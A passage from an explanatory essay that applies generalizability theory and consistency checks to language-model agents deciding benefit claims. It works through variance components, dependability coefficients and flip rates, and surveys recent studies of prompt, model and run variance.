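A larger study has the same problem if it observes each combination only once. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) crossed 300 writers with two tasks, six programs that turn text into numbers and four methods that turn those numbers into a mark. It used the 14,400 scores to estimate 15 variance components, but the last component combined the four-way interaction with error.

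Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve this either. It shrinks the run component, but the analysis then counts the fixed outcome of a close decision as an interaction.

### Two coefficients

Examiners had this problem long before language models, because a pupil's mark depends on the question and the marker as well as on the pupil. Classical test theory divided a mark into a true score and a single error term. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), divides the error by source. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a fuller modern treatment.

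The method starts with a *generalizability study*, which collects scores and estimates the variance components. A *design study*, which Brennan calls a decision study, then uses those components to predict how well a different arrangement would work, without collecting new scores.

Both steps rely on a *universe score*. For the hospital claim, this is the average score it would get across all the models, prompts and runs that the office would accept as equally good. Error is the difference between the claim's actual score and that average.

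The *dependability coefficient*, written Φ, uses absolute error, which includes every component except the case component:

Φ = σ²(case) / [σ²(case) + absolute error variance]

The *generalizability coefficient* has the same form but uses relative error, which leaves out the effects of the model, the prompt and their interaction because these raise or lower all claims equally. In the three-claim example, a single call has a dependability of 440 / 495.3 = 0.89 and a generalizability of 440 / 448 = 0.98.

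The office needs the dependability coefficient if it accepts claims that reach a fixed score, because a strict model could score the hospital claim below that cutoff. The generalizability coefficient would be enough if the office ranked the claims each week and accepted the best ten, because a model that takes 10 points off every claim doesn't change their order.

### How to use six calls

Suppose the office runs a larger pilot study, again with scores from 0 to 100, and estimates these components:

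| Source | Variance component |
|---|---|
| Case | 60 |
| Model | 15 |
| Prompt | 5 |
| Case × model | 12 |
| Case × prompt | 3 |
| Run | 5 |

The remaining interactions are set to zero to keep the sums short. With one call per claim, the error variance is 15 + 5 + 12 + 3 + 5 = 40, so the dependability is 60 / 100 = 0.60.

Averaging reduces a component only if the calls vary the source it comes from. With M models, P prompts and R runs of each combination, the error variance is

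15/M + 5/P + 12/M + 3/P + 5/(M × P × R)

Six runs of one model with one prompt reduce only the last term, from 5 to 0.83. The dependability becomes 60 / 95.83 = 0.63, barely better than with one call. Three models crossed with two prompts also take six calls, but they reduce every term:

15/3 + 5/2 + 12/3 + 3/2 + 5/6 = 13.83

The dependability is then 60 / 73.83 = 0.81. The next table adds two other ways to use six calls. The standard error is the square root of the absolute error variance.

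| Calls for each claim | Standard error, in points | Dependability | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 6.3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| One model, one prompt, six runs | 6.0 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| One model, six prompts | 5.4 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Three models, two prompts | 3.7 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Six models, one prompt | 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Using six models with one prompt would gain 0.01, but the office would have to pay for and maintain three more models. A million runs of one model with one prompt would still give only 0.63.

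Classical test theory's formula for lengthening a test, the Spearman–Brown formula, would give 0.90 for any of these sets of six calls, because it divides the whole error variance by six: 60 / (60 + 40/6) = 0.90. This is correct only if each call uses a new model and a new prompt. Brennan (1992) shows the same mistake with invented essay marks in a teaching module also called *Generalizability Theory*. Doubling the number of essay questions from three to six, with two markers throughout, raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.82, while the classical formula predicts 0.85. The classical prediction is too high because adding questions doesn't reduce the error from markers' differing opinions of the same pupils.

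More calls can even give a less dependable result than fewer if they vary something that contributes little variance. In an assessment marked by people, Brennan found that pupils' relative performance varied a great deal from task to task, while the markers hardly differed. The projected dependability was 0.80 for ten tasks with one marker but only 0.70 for five tasks with three markers, which required 15 marks per pupil instead of ten.

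A design study can compare only the sources of variance that the earlier analysis separated. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, gives a formula for deciding whether an audit needs more runs, more models or both. But the variance components it reports come from a simpler analysis that treats each pairing of a model with a prompt as one unit. That analysis measures how much repeated runs vary within a pairing, without separating the model's effect from the prompt's when pairings differ.

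A good reason to cross everything in the pilot study is that an office can use the results to predict how an uncrossed arrangement would perform, but often can't do the reverse. For instance, the office could predict the effect of giving each of the three models two wordings of its own, six in all. The prompt terms would then be divided by six instead of two, and dependability would rise from 0.81 to 0.84. If the pilot had used that arrangement, it could not have separated the prompt component from the interaction between model and prompt.

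### What a high coefficient doesn't guarantee

The coefficient depends on the claims as well as the agent. If another office received more similar claims, with a case component of 20, the same agent would have a dependability of 20 / 60 = 0.33, but its standard error would still be 6.3 points. Brennan advises almost always reporting the error variances with a coefficient. For a claimant, the standard error is probably more useful than the coefficient.

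He also describes a version of the dependability coefficient for decisions with a cut-off. It adds the squared distance between the average score and the cut-off to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. With an average of 50 and a cut-off of 70, the coefficient for one call rises from 0.60 to (60 + 400) / (60 + 400 + 40) = 0.92. This is reasonable, since most claims are so far below 70 that errors of a few points won't change the decision. But the high coefficient doesn't make the decision reliable for the woman from the hospital if her universe score is 73. With normally distributed errors and a standard error of 6.3, about one call in three would put her below the cut-off.

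The calculation also changes if the office wants to rank models by strictness instead of measuring the claims. Suppose it gives each model the same 100 claims once, with the same prompt. The differences between models are now the signal, and the interaction and run noise average out over the claims. The generalizability coefficient is 15 / (15 + 12/100 + 5/100) = 0.99. So an office can rank models by strictness very precisely and still have an unreliable score for each claimant.

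*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses this flexibility to examine whether a model has stable preferences among outcomes. The study crosses models, outcomes and instruments (procedures for measuring a preference). It divides the variance component for the three-way interaction by the sum of that component and the model × outcome component. A ratio near 1 means that a model's order of preference depends so much on the instrument that the measurement describes the combination of model and instrument, not the model alone.

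### Random sources and fixed choices

The calculations so far treat models as a random sample from a larger set. They estimate how close a score is to the average over all the models the office might have used. If the office will only ever use one model, it could reasonably treat that model as *fixed* and estimate how close a score is to that model's own average.

Fixing the model changes the calculation in two ways. The model's general strictness no longer counts as error, because it is the same every time. Its particular reactions to cases also move from error to signal, because they too would recur. For six runs of one model with one prompt, the results are:

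| What the office would keep the same | Signal | Error | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model nor prompt | 60 | 35.8 | 0.63 |
| The model | 60 + 12 = 72 | 8.8 | 0.89 |
| The model and the prompt | 60 + 12 + 3 = 75 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

The agent and its scores are identical in all three rows, yet a vendor could truthfully cite 0.99 and a critic 0.63. In Brennan's essay example, treating the questions as fixed raises the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88, but the investigator then can't conclude anything about how pupils would do on other questions.

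Researchers who study language models have treated some sources of variance as random and others as fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats human and AI markers as random because they represent larger sets of possible markers. Messing treats prompts as random but models as fixed, because people usually choose a model on purpose and seldom want to generalise to other models.

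Messing's reasoning suits an office that wants to know whether a claimant would get the same score tomorrow, but less so if the provider might replace the model next month or a claimant asks whether another reasonable decider would have agreed. Publishing both coefficients and stating what each measures would require nothing extra.

Treating models as random also has a weakness, because nobody draws them at random. Brennan concedes that even exam questions are seldom sampled at random, but considers the assumption a useful idealisation. It is harder to accept for models trained on much the same text. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with human experts' ratings.

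Shared habits like these distort the components. If every model misreads the woman's discharge date in the same way, the error becomes part of her claim's average, and the analysis counts it as a real difference between cases. So all the models could be wrong even with a dependability of 0.81.

### Whether prompt variants ask the same question

The prompt component measures the effect of wording only if the variants present the same decision. Messing requires that the task, the inserted material, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method stay the same across variants. One of his own prompts did not meet these requirements. It left out the instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, and the software cut off many of the replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

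Romanou and colleagues checked whether each of their variants kept the expected answer and the information needed to reach it. A language model judged samples of every type of change, and three human experts also labelled samples of the riskiest types, such as typing errors and merged words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the variant kept everything crucial.

That check relies on a known right answer, which the hospital claim doesn't have. "Refuse late claims unless there was good cause" and "accept late claims if there was good cause" look equivalent but may differ in who has to prove what. When the file proves nothing either way, an officer could read the first as an instruction to refuse and the second as leaving the matter open. If the agent's scores differ between them, it may be responding to that difference. The office could ask several officers whether they would treat the two instructions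 alike. It should decide whether to keep both variants before it sees the scores, because dropping one for giving odd results would make the prompt component look smaller than it is.

### Yes-or-no decisions

The law of total variance holds exactly for decisions coded as 0 and 1, but the effects of models and prompts on those decisions are harder to add up. A model may raise some claims' chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points, but it can't do so for a claim that already has a 95% chance.

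A *logistic mixed model* avoids this by adding the effects on the scale of log-odds:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = overall mean + case + model + prompt + interactions

Here p is the probability of acceptance. Suppose a generous model adds 1 to the log-odds of every claim. The hospital claim's chance of acceptance rises from 0.30 to 0.54, while a nearly hopeless claim's rises from 0.02 to 0.05. The logistic model describes this without an interaction. An analysis of the raw decisions would show an interaction, because the generous model adds 24 percentage points to one claim's chance and 3 to the other's.

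Both descriptions are valid, but their shares of variance aren't comparable. The logistic formula also has no separate effect for chance between runs, since p already determines it. When Messing refitted his multiple-choice results on the log-odds scale, the share due to differences between questions hardly changed (72.2% and 71.4%), but the share due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. Claimants experience probabilities, so an office might estimate the effects with the logistic model and convert them to the probability scale before reporting them.

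### Negative estimates and too few models

An estimated variance can be negative, even though a true variance can't, because the estimate is calculated by subtracting one uncertain number from another. In the example with three claims and two models, if the two runs behind each score were 6 points apart instead of 4, the variance of a single run would be (9 + 9) / 1 = 18, and the variance of the average of two runs would be 9. The remainder was 8, so the estimate for the interaction would be 8 − 9 = −1.

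Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* does, following Cronbach and Brennan. Another option is restricted maximum likelihood, which finds the components that best fit the data and normally rules out negative values from the start. Either way, an estimate of zero from three claims doesn't show that the models react to claims alike, because the study was too small to detect a difference.

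The model component is often the least certain estimate, because studies usually include far fewer models than cases. The figure of 47.3 rests on a single comparison, the 10-point gap between model A and model B. If model effects are normally distributed and the remainder of 8 is taken as exact, a 95% confidence interval for the component runs from about 7 to about 51,000. Scores between 0 and 100 can't have a variance above 2,500, so the data provide no useful upper limit. With ten models and the same mean squares, the interval would narrow to between 21 and 164. Adding more claims would hardly help, because two models provide only one gap between models, however many claims they score.

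*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether some models remain safer than others when the benchmark or the scaffold (the software around the model) changes. With five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient was 0.25. The researchers redrew the five models at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and got a 95% interval of 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be worthless or good. They projected a coefficient of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, but that projection uses the same uncertain variance components.

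An office with only two or three models could skip the model component and report the differences between the models directly. A statement like "Model B scores claims 10 points higher on average, and the hospital claim 6 points higher" requires no assumption about other models. If the office does estimate a component, it can repeat the analysis with each model left out in turn, as Messing did with his judges. If the estimate changes a lot when one model is left out, it mostly reflected that model.

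## What published variance studies have found

Since late 2025, several research groups have split the variance in language models' outputs by source. They studied lists of ideas, test answers and ratings of texts. Their results seem to contradict each other, with the prompt accounting for less than 1% of the variance in one study and about half in another.

### Strategies, rewordings and typing errors

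*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) examines what drives the originality of a model's ideas. The researchers asked 12 models what one could do with a plastic bottle. Each model answered ten prompts 100 times each, for a total of 12,000 responses. An automatic scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5, and a response's score was the average over its ideas. The researchers also counted the ideas in each response, a measure called fluency.

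For originality, the choice of model accounted for 40.9% of the variance and the prompt for 36.4%. Another 12.1% came from particular models doing unusually well or badly with particular prompts, and 10.6% from differences between runs. For fluency, the number of ideas produced, the model accounted for 51.3%, differences between runs for 33.7% and the prompt for only 4.2%. The prompt's small share is unsurprising because the prompts weren't designed to change the number of ideas.

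The 36.4% is a poor measure of sensitivity to wording. Five of the ten prompts added a strategy, such as avoiding generic ideas or answering as the most creative person on the planet. Four others changed only the phrasing, format, order or spelling of the basic prompt, and the responses were about as original as before. So most of the variance attributed to the prompt came from asking for something different. Similarly, if the benefits office added "give claimants the benefit of the doubt" to its instruction, it would want the decisions to change, so that change wouldn't be noise.

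A small change to a prompt can have a side effect. When one prompt banned titles and colons, the models complied almost perfectly, but they also listed fewer ideas and repeated common ones word for word.

Romanou and colleagues found much larger effects from surface changes. They tested eight models on questions from six multiple-choice tests and two tests of programming and arithmetic. They altered the questions by inserting typos, splitting or merging words, putting stray characters around the question, adding a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrasing. These changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for more than about 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

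Damaged words generally lowered accuracy more than rephrasing did. Across the multiple-choice tests, the worst word-level change lowered Claude's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the worst paraphrase. GPT-5 lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively, though it ran with minimal reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, lost 21.6 points to stray characters and nothing to paraphrase. An office can proofread its own instruction, so most typing errors its agent encounters will be in claimants' letters.

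These shares are upper bounds because each change was run only once. If the agent accepts a claim with probability 0.3 under every wording, it would accept it about six times across 20 wordings with one run each. The decisions would have a variance of 0.21, and the calculation would attribute all of it to the prompt, although the wording made no difference. The overstatement is probably smaller for Claude, which ran at temperature 0.

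### Models that read the same text differently

When models judge other systems' work, the choice of judge can be the largest source of variance in the verdicts. Messing had three models judge whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, using prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. He varied the judging prompt and the temperature, and repeated the calls. Differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses (case × judge) for 16.7%. The main effect of the judging prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

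The prompt's wording still mattered, since another 12.4% of the variance came from the interaction between prompt and judge. Rewording the prompt shifted the judges by different amounts, which largely cancelled out across the panel. An office using a single model would get that model's full shift. Three judges are a small panel, but when Messing left out each one in turn, the judge-related terms together still accounted for 68 to 83% of the variance.

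All these figures are shares of the variance in the overall safety rating, which is an average, and not in single verdicts. Run noise is large for a single response but nearly vanishes in an average over many responses and repeated calls. A judge's strictness doesn't average out, because it affects every response. Suppose the variance is 2 for strictness and 10 for runs. Runs then account for 10/12, or 83%, of the variance in one verdict. In one judge's average over 141 responses with one run each, they contribute 10/141 = 0.07, about 3% of the total of 2.07. An office that reports its monthly acceptance rate could therefore focus on the model's strictness and mostly ignore run noise. Run noise still matters to the woman from the hospital, because she gets a single decision.

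Messing then used a design study to project the precision and cost of 360 arrangements. Compared with one judge, one prompt and no repeats, three judges with three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. At no extra cost, using fewer responses and more judges would reduce the standard error by 9%. He recommends running a small pilot before copying any of these arrangements, because the shares of variance differ from one application to another.

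In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven inexpensive models from different providers score transcripts of 1,946 conference calls in which managers of large American companies answered analysts' questions. Each model scored every transcript once on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, with identical prompts and at temperature 0. On average, only 34.4% of the variance came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring higher or lower than others overall. The remaining 32.2% combines model-specific differences on particular transcripts with random variation between runs.

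The transcripts' share was 74% for sentiment, 13% for integrity and only 4% for the measure with the most explicit rule. For that measure, the prompt listed seven kinds of specific detail, such as names, dates and sums of money, and told the models to count them and divide by the number of words. One model's median count was 12 and another's was 100. The models also miscounted the words, with totals ranging from about a tenth of the true figure to more than double it. Substituting the true word counts raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47, still below the average of 0.52 for all 13 measures. The benefits office can easily avoid this kind of error by using ordinary software to count the 30 days.

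Other disagreements look more like Hart's penumbra. On a November 2024 call, managers of Best Buy, an electronics retailer, discussed how import tariffs might affect prices. OpenAI's model gave the call a political risk score of 0.75, citing the tariffs. Alibaba's model Qwen gave it 0, though its response mentioned the same discussion. The prompt required a score of 0 if the text made no explicit reference to political risk, and the models evidently differed on whether a tariff counts.

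Boustanifar and Mansouri also checked whether the models disagreed most about calls that were hard to interpret. They found no link between the models' disagreement and later disagreement among financial analysts, and concluded that much of the models' disagreement came from the models themselves. The test is indirect, because the analysts were forecasting earnings and the models were describing a text. The models' stated confidence didn't help identify doubtful cases either. When both models in a pair were at least as confident as their own median, their average correlation was slightly lower, at 0.48. An office would be unwise to rely on its agent's stated confidence when choosing claims for an officer to review.

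Averaging the seven models helped more with ranking than with absolute levels. The average had a generalizability coefficient of 0.84 across the 13 measures. Its dependability coefficient, which matters for an office with a fixed cut-off, was 0.72 and exceeded 0.80 for only five of the measures.

### Chance between runs

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 models 30 times on each of six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets. It separately tested one small model with ten reasoning strategies, such as taking a vote among several answers or searching through possible steps. What it calls repeat effects accounted for 0.6% of the variance across models and 1.2% across strategies, so chance seems to have mattered little, though 26.7% and 24.8% of the variance, respectively, remained unexplained.

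Most of that remainder is probably run noise too. The analysis assigned variance first to tasks and systems, then to the difficulty of each problem and each system's reactions to particular problems, then to repeat effects, and then to the amount of text the system had used. A repeat effect occurs when a system does better or worse than usual across a whole task in one run. If a system solves problem 5 and fails problem 8 in one run, then does the opposite in the next, its average doesn't change and there is no repeat effect. Potatmitis and colleagues leave this variation within single problems to future work, so their analysis has no separate term for it and it would end up in the remainder.

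The sizes of the reported effects fit this reading. Wang shows that when chance acts independently on each question, the variance of a run's average equals the average variance within a question divided by the number of questions. The tasks in *ReasonBENCH* had between 50 and 109 problems, so run noise of about 25% on single problems would produce repeat effects of roughly 0.2 to 0.5%, a little below the reported figures. When the agent decides a person's claim only once, the relevant share is closer to 25% than to 1%.

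In *ReasonBENCH*, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 didn't make the scores of repeated runs more alike, but the two judges in Yagubyan's study became more consistent at temperature 0. Many of the strategies in *ReasonBENCH* chain several calls together, and some make random choices of their own, so its temperature result may not apply to an agent that gives one verdict. Replacing the model's own scoring of intermediate steps with a perfect check reduced the variation on the arithmetic puzzles. An office could try to reduce variation in a similar way, by using software to check dates and documents before the agent weighs them.

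Wang compared the noise from running a model repeatedly on the same question with the noise from the choice of questions. A *paired comparison* takes the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, which cancels out most of the effect of question difficulty. Suppose model A answers an easy, a middling and a hard question correctly with probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, and model B with 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. For A alone, the choice of questions contributes a variance of 0.135 and repeated runs contribute 0.115. For the difference between A and B, the choice of questions contributes only 0.002 and repeated runs contribute 0.258.

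In Wang's data, which cover many tests and millions of answers, the answers usually contributed more noise than the questions in such comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to the answers. On CRUXEval, a programming test, the answers contributed more noise at temperature 0.8, but the questions contributed more at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. All of these tests have correct answers, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

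### Why the shares differ

The next table gives percentages of variance. A dash means the study held the source fixed or did not separate it. Some figures are sums or differences of published ones, and the shares for Wang are calculated from the ratio of the standard errors.

| Study and outcome | Cases | Model or judge | Prompt | Interactions | Runs or remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | – | 40.9 | 36.4 | 12.1 | 10.6 |
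| Haase and colleagues, fluency | – | 51.3 | 4.2 | 10.8 | 33.7 |
| Messing, average safety rating | 20.8 | 43.8 | under 0.5 | 29.1 | under 1 |
| Messing, average test score | 79.9 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 10.5 | under 1 |
| Boustanifar and Mansouri, mean of 13 measures | 34.4 | 33.4 | – | – | 32.2 |
| Potatmitis and colleagues, 12 models | 71.9, with models and interactions | – | – | – | 0.6 repeats, 26.7 remainder |
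| Potatmitis and colleagues, ten strategies | 68.3, with strategies and interactions | – | – | – | 1.2 repeats, 24.8 remainder |
| Romanou and colleagues, most open models | about 50 | – | up to about 50 | – | – |
| Romanou and colleagues, commercial models | under 75 | – | over 25, with run noise | – | – |
| Wang, pairs of models on MATH500 | under 20 | – | – | – | over 80 |

The studies disagree most about MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Prompt changes account for over half the variance in Romanou and colleagues' study but 2.7% in Messing's. Messing tried four prompt variants, all sensible ways of asking the questions, whereas Romanou and colleagues also damaged the text. They counted every answer that changed, while Messing analysed average scores, which hide many such changes. Their figure also includes run noise and draws on several small models.

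The choice of models also affects how much of the variance is due to the model. Haase and colleagues tested models ranging from Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion parameters, to Gemini 3 Pro, so this share was likely to be large. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that newer frontier models disagreed less than inexpensive ones, though a substantial gap remained. An office choosing between three similar models would probably see a smaller share than either study reports.

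Haase and colleagues used only one object, the bottle, so they had no variance between cases, and every other source of variance looks larger as a result. Each originality score averages about 48 ideas, which cancels out some of the chance variation before the analysis begins, while fluency is a single count per response. This may be part of the reason the run share is three times as large for fluency as for originality.

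The studies give different advice about repeating runs because they measured different things. Wang compared models on the same questions, where most of the error from the choice of questions cancels, and recommends averaging several answers to each question. Messing wanted one model's average over questions in general, and the choice of questions was the main source of error. In Messing's test of MMLU, asking every question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan chosen by design study. Even in a paired comparison, adding a question reduces both the noise from the choice of questions and the noise between runs, while repeating a question reduces only the noise between runs. An office comparing two agents should therefore test them on more claims while it has suitable ones, and repeat runs when it has used them up.

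### Conclusions that depend on the model

Variation of this size can change the results of research that uses models to label data. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which Messing cites, re-evaluated 37 labelling tasks while varying the model and the prompt. With state-of-the-art models, 31% of the hypotheses tested led to incorrect conclusions. Someone who chose the model and prompt in bad faith could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

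Boustanifar and Mansouri found that the same problem can arise without bad faith. They tested whether each model's scores were related to how a company's share price moved around the call. For climate risk, the estimated effect ranged from −0.4 to +0.2 across models, and only Qwen's scores gave a significant result. For sentiment, all seven models gave a significant positive effect, but its size differed by up to 60%. If the benefits office used an agent's scores to study whether claimants with poor English have weaker cases, its answer could depend on which model it had bought.

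Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct for the choice of judge and prompt. In simulations by Messing, researchers compared chatbots using one judge and one prompt and reported a 95% confidence interval. With 100 comparisons, the interval contained the whole panel's average result about 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, it did so only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt, which differed from the panel's. Averaging over three judges and five prompts fixed the intervals. It also raised agreement with human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges gave scores, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner.

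### From scores to decisions under rules

The percentages don't apply to the benefits office, because its claims, models and instructions would produce different ones, but several of the mechanisms probably do. A model's general strictness would affect the acceptance rate no matter how many claims the office averaged, and run noise would affect individual claimants even if that rate hardly changed.

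Messing's safety ratings are fairly close to decisions under a standard, since the judges had to decide whether each response was safe. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the variance was concentrated in borderline cases, where judges disagreed about whether a refusal was good enough. Late claims may also be mostly clear, with a few borderline cases. If 94 of 100 claims always get the same decision and the agent accepts each of the other six with probability 0.3, the average run variance is only 0.013, but for those six claims it is 0.21. An office should therefore analyse its borderline claims separately, choosing them from the files before it sees how much the agent's decisions vary.

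In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, models given an explicit counting rule still disagreed, so explicit instructions don't necessarily make models agree. This result is poor evidence about "good cause", though, because much of the disagreement came from bad arithmetic. The model votes studied by Clifford and colleagues are a better match, since each vote applied a written principle to a case. Most of the disagreement between models also appeared when one model voted twice. The comparison doesn't cover changes to the wording of the principles, so an office would have to test those on its own instruction.

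## Testing decisions for consistency

Estimating variance components takes scores from many combinations of model and prompt, but an office can find some faults with far fewer by looking for decisions that contradict each other. Suppose the agent accepts the hospital claim, then refuses it after a clerk corrects a typing error in the instruction. No single reading of "good cause" supports both decisions, and the office can see this without knowing which one is right.

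Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method for testing models whose individual decisions people can't verify. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

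Each check pairs a condition P on the inputs with a condition Q on the right answers. Whenever P holds, Q must hold too, so the outputs of the model f should also satisfy it:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In an *invariance* check, P requires the inputs to be equivalent and Q requires the answers to match. In a *monotonicity* check, P requires one input to be stronger than the other in some respect, and Q requires the answer not to move in the opposite direction. A single counterexample proves that a model is inconsistent, but a model can pass any number of checks and still be inconsistent.

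Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. Rotating or mirroring a board makes no difference to the game if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. The program rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In 20.2% of 200,000 such positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05, and in 0.09% they differed by more than 0.5. When the program searched eight times as many positions before each rating, failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find bad cases found up to nine times more failures than random sampling, so a low failure rate on ordinary cases gives little protection against people who look for exceptions.

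They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions, and it was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes. That model is long out of date, but the test works on any model.

The method assumes that a right answer exists, even if nobody knows it, but in Hart's penumbra there may not be one. A failed check on the hospital claim still proves that the agent isn't applying one reading of the rule to everybody, but not that either decision was a mistake.

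### Four tests on the hospital claim

The office can apply the method to the hospital claim in four ways.

| Test | What the tester changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Nothing | The decision stays the same |
| Paraphrase | "Unless there was good cause" becomes "except where good cause existed" | The decision stays the same |
| Irrelevant fact | The claimant's surname | The decision stays the same |
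| Relevant fact | The hospital stay lasts three weeks instead of two | Acceptance becomes more likely, or at least no less likely |

Repetition should come first, because chance variation between runs can make an agent appear to fail the other tests. Suppose the third week in hospital raises the probability of acceptance from 0.30 to 0.45, as it should. If the tester runs each version once, there is still about a 17% chance (0.30 × 0.55) that the agent will accept the two-week stay and refuse the three-week stay. The tester therefore has to compare acceptance rates over many runs. Even with 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a drop from 45% to 38% could easily be chance.

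Changing the surname is a safe way to test an irrelevant fact, but changing the spelling isn't, because poor English can help to explain a missed deadline. A relevant fact must point clearly in one direction. A brother who visited the woman every day might confirm her story, but he could also have posted the form for her. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that always hold, so that every violation was a real fault, and accepted that they would find fewer faults.

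Paraphrases can also change more than the wording. Yagubyan treated two prompts for judging models as equivalent, but only one told the model to think step by step. The extra reasoning may have caused some of the changed verdicts.

### Flip rates and agreement

The *flip rate* is the share of comparisons in which the decision changes. Researchers calculate it either by comparing pairs of runs or by comparing each run with the most common decision, as Yagubyan did. If the hospital claim has a 0.3 chance of acceptance, the first method gives a flip rate of 42% and the second gives 30%. By the second method, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts never varied on some questions, but on one question 46% of them differed from the most common verdict.

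A flip rate can look low simply because most cases are easy. Suppose the agent decides 100 late claims under each of two wordings. It accepts six claims under both wordings, refuses 86 under both, and changes its decision on eight, four in each direction. The flip rate is 8% and the agreement is 92%. But each wording leads to only ten acceptances, so two deciders who each picked ten claims at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of claims. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the agent achieved:

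κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

If the agent had instead accepted 46 claims under both wordings, refused 46 under both and changed its decision on the same eight, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. An office that wants to know how many claimants a rewording affects needs the flip rate. Kappa is more useful for judging whether the agent distinguishes the claims in the same way under both wordings.

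To separate the effect of rewording from chance, a tester can subtract the flip rate under plain repetition. This works well if repeated runs seldom disagree, but it can fail badly on close calls. Suppose a new wording lowers the hospital claim's chance of acceptance from 0.3 to 0.2. A run under the old wording and a run under the new one then disagree with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Two runs under the old wording disagree with probability 0.42, so the rewording appears to make the agent more consistent, although it cut the woman's chances by a third. The correct baseline is the average repetition rate under both wordings, (0.42 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.37, which leaves an excess of 0.01, the square of the change in probability. Comparing the two acceptance rates directly is easier and also shows the direction of the change.

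### What changes a judging model's verdict

Several studies have applied these tests to language models that judge texts or other systems' behaviour. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, had four models read 3,822 short responses to questions such as which of two tired employees lacked stamina. The models decided whether each response pointed to one person, the other or neither. The researchers then added typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation at a level they considered realistic. The first three columns of figures show flip rates as percentages, and the last two show how many verdicts changed in each direction when the text contained only typing errors.

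| Judge | Lost punctuation | Typing errors | All three | Neutral to one-sided | One-sided to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 112 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 240 | 2 |

The newer judges were fairly stable, and some of GPT-5.4's few changes might have occurred on a second reading of the clean text. Llama's changes went almost entirely one way. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a neutral verdict depends on the whole passage, while a one-sided verdict can rest on a fragment that survives the errors. The benefits office should check its own agent for a similar pattern, because a flip rate of 10% would be much more worrying if every change turned an acceptance into a refusal for someone who spells badly. The researchers didn't have people confirm that the altered texts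 kept their meaning, though the alterations affected only spelling, punctuation and filler words.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) changed the rules while keeping the cases the same. Four small commercial models read records of AI agents' actions and judged each record safe or unsafe under a written policy. Three people certified that a rewritten policy matched the original in its force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and implied threshold. Changing "refuse unless there was good cause" to "accept if there was good cause" would probably fail this check because the default rule would differ.

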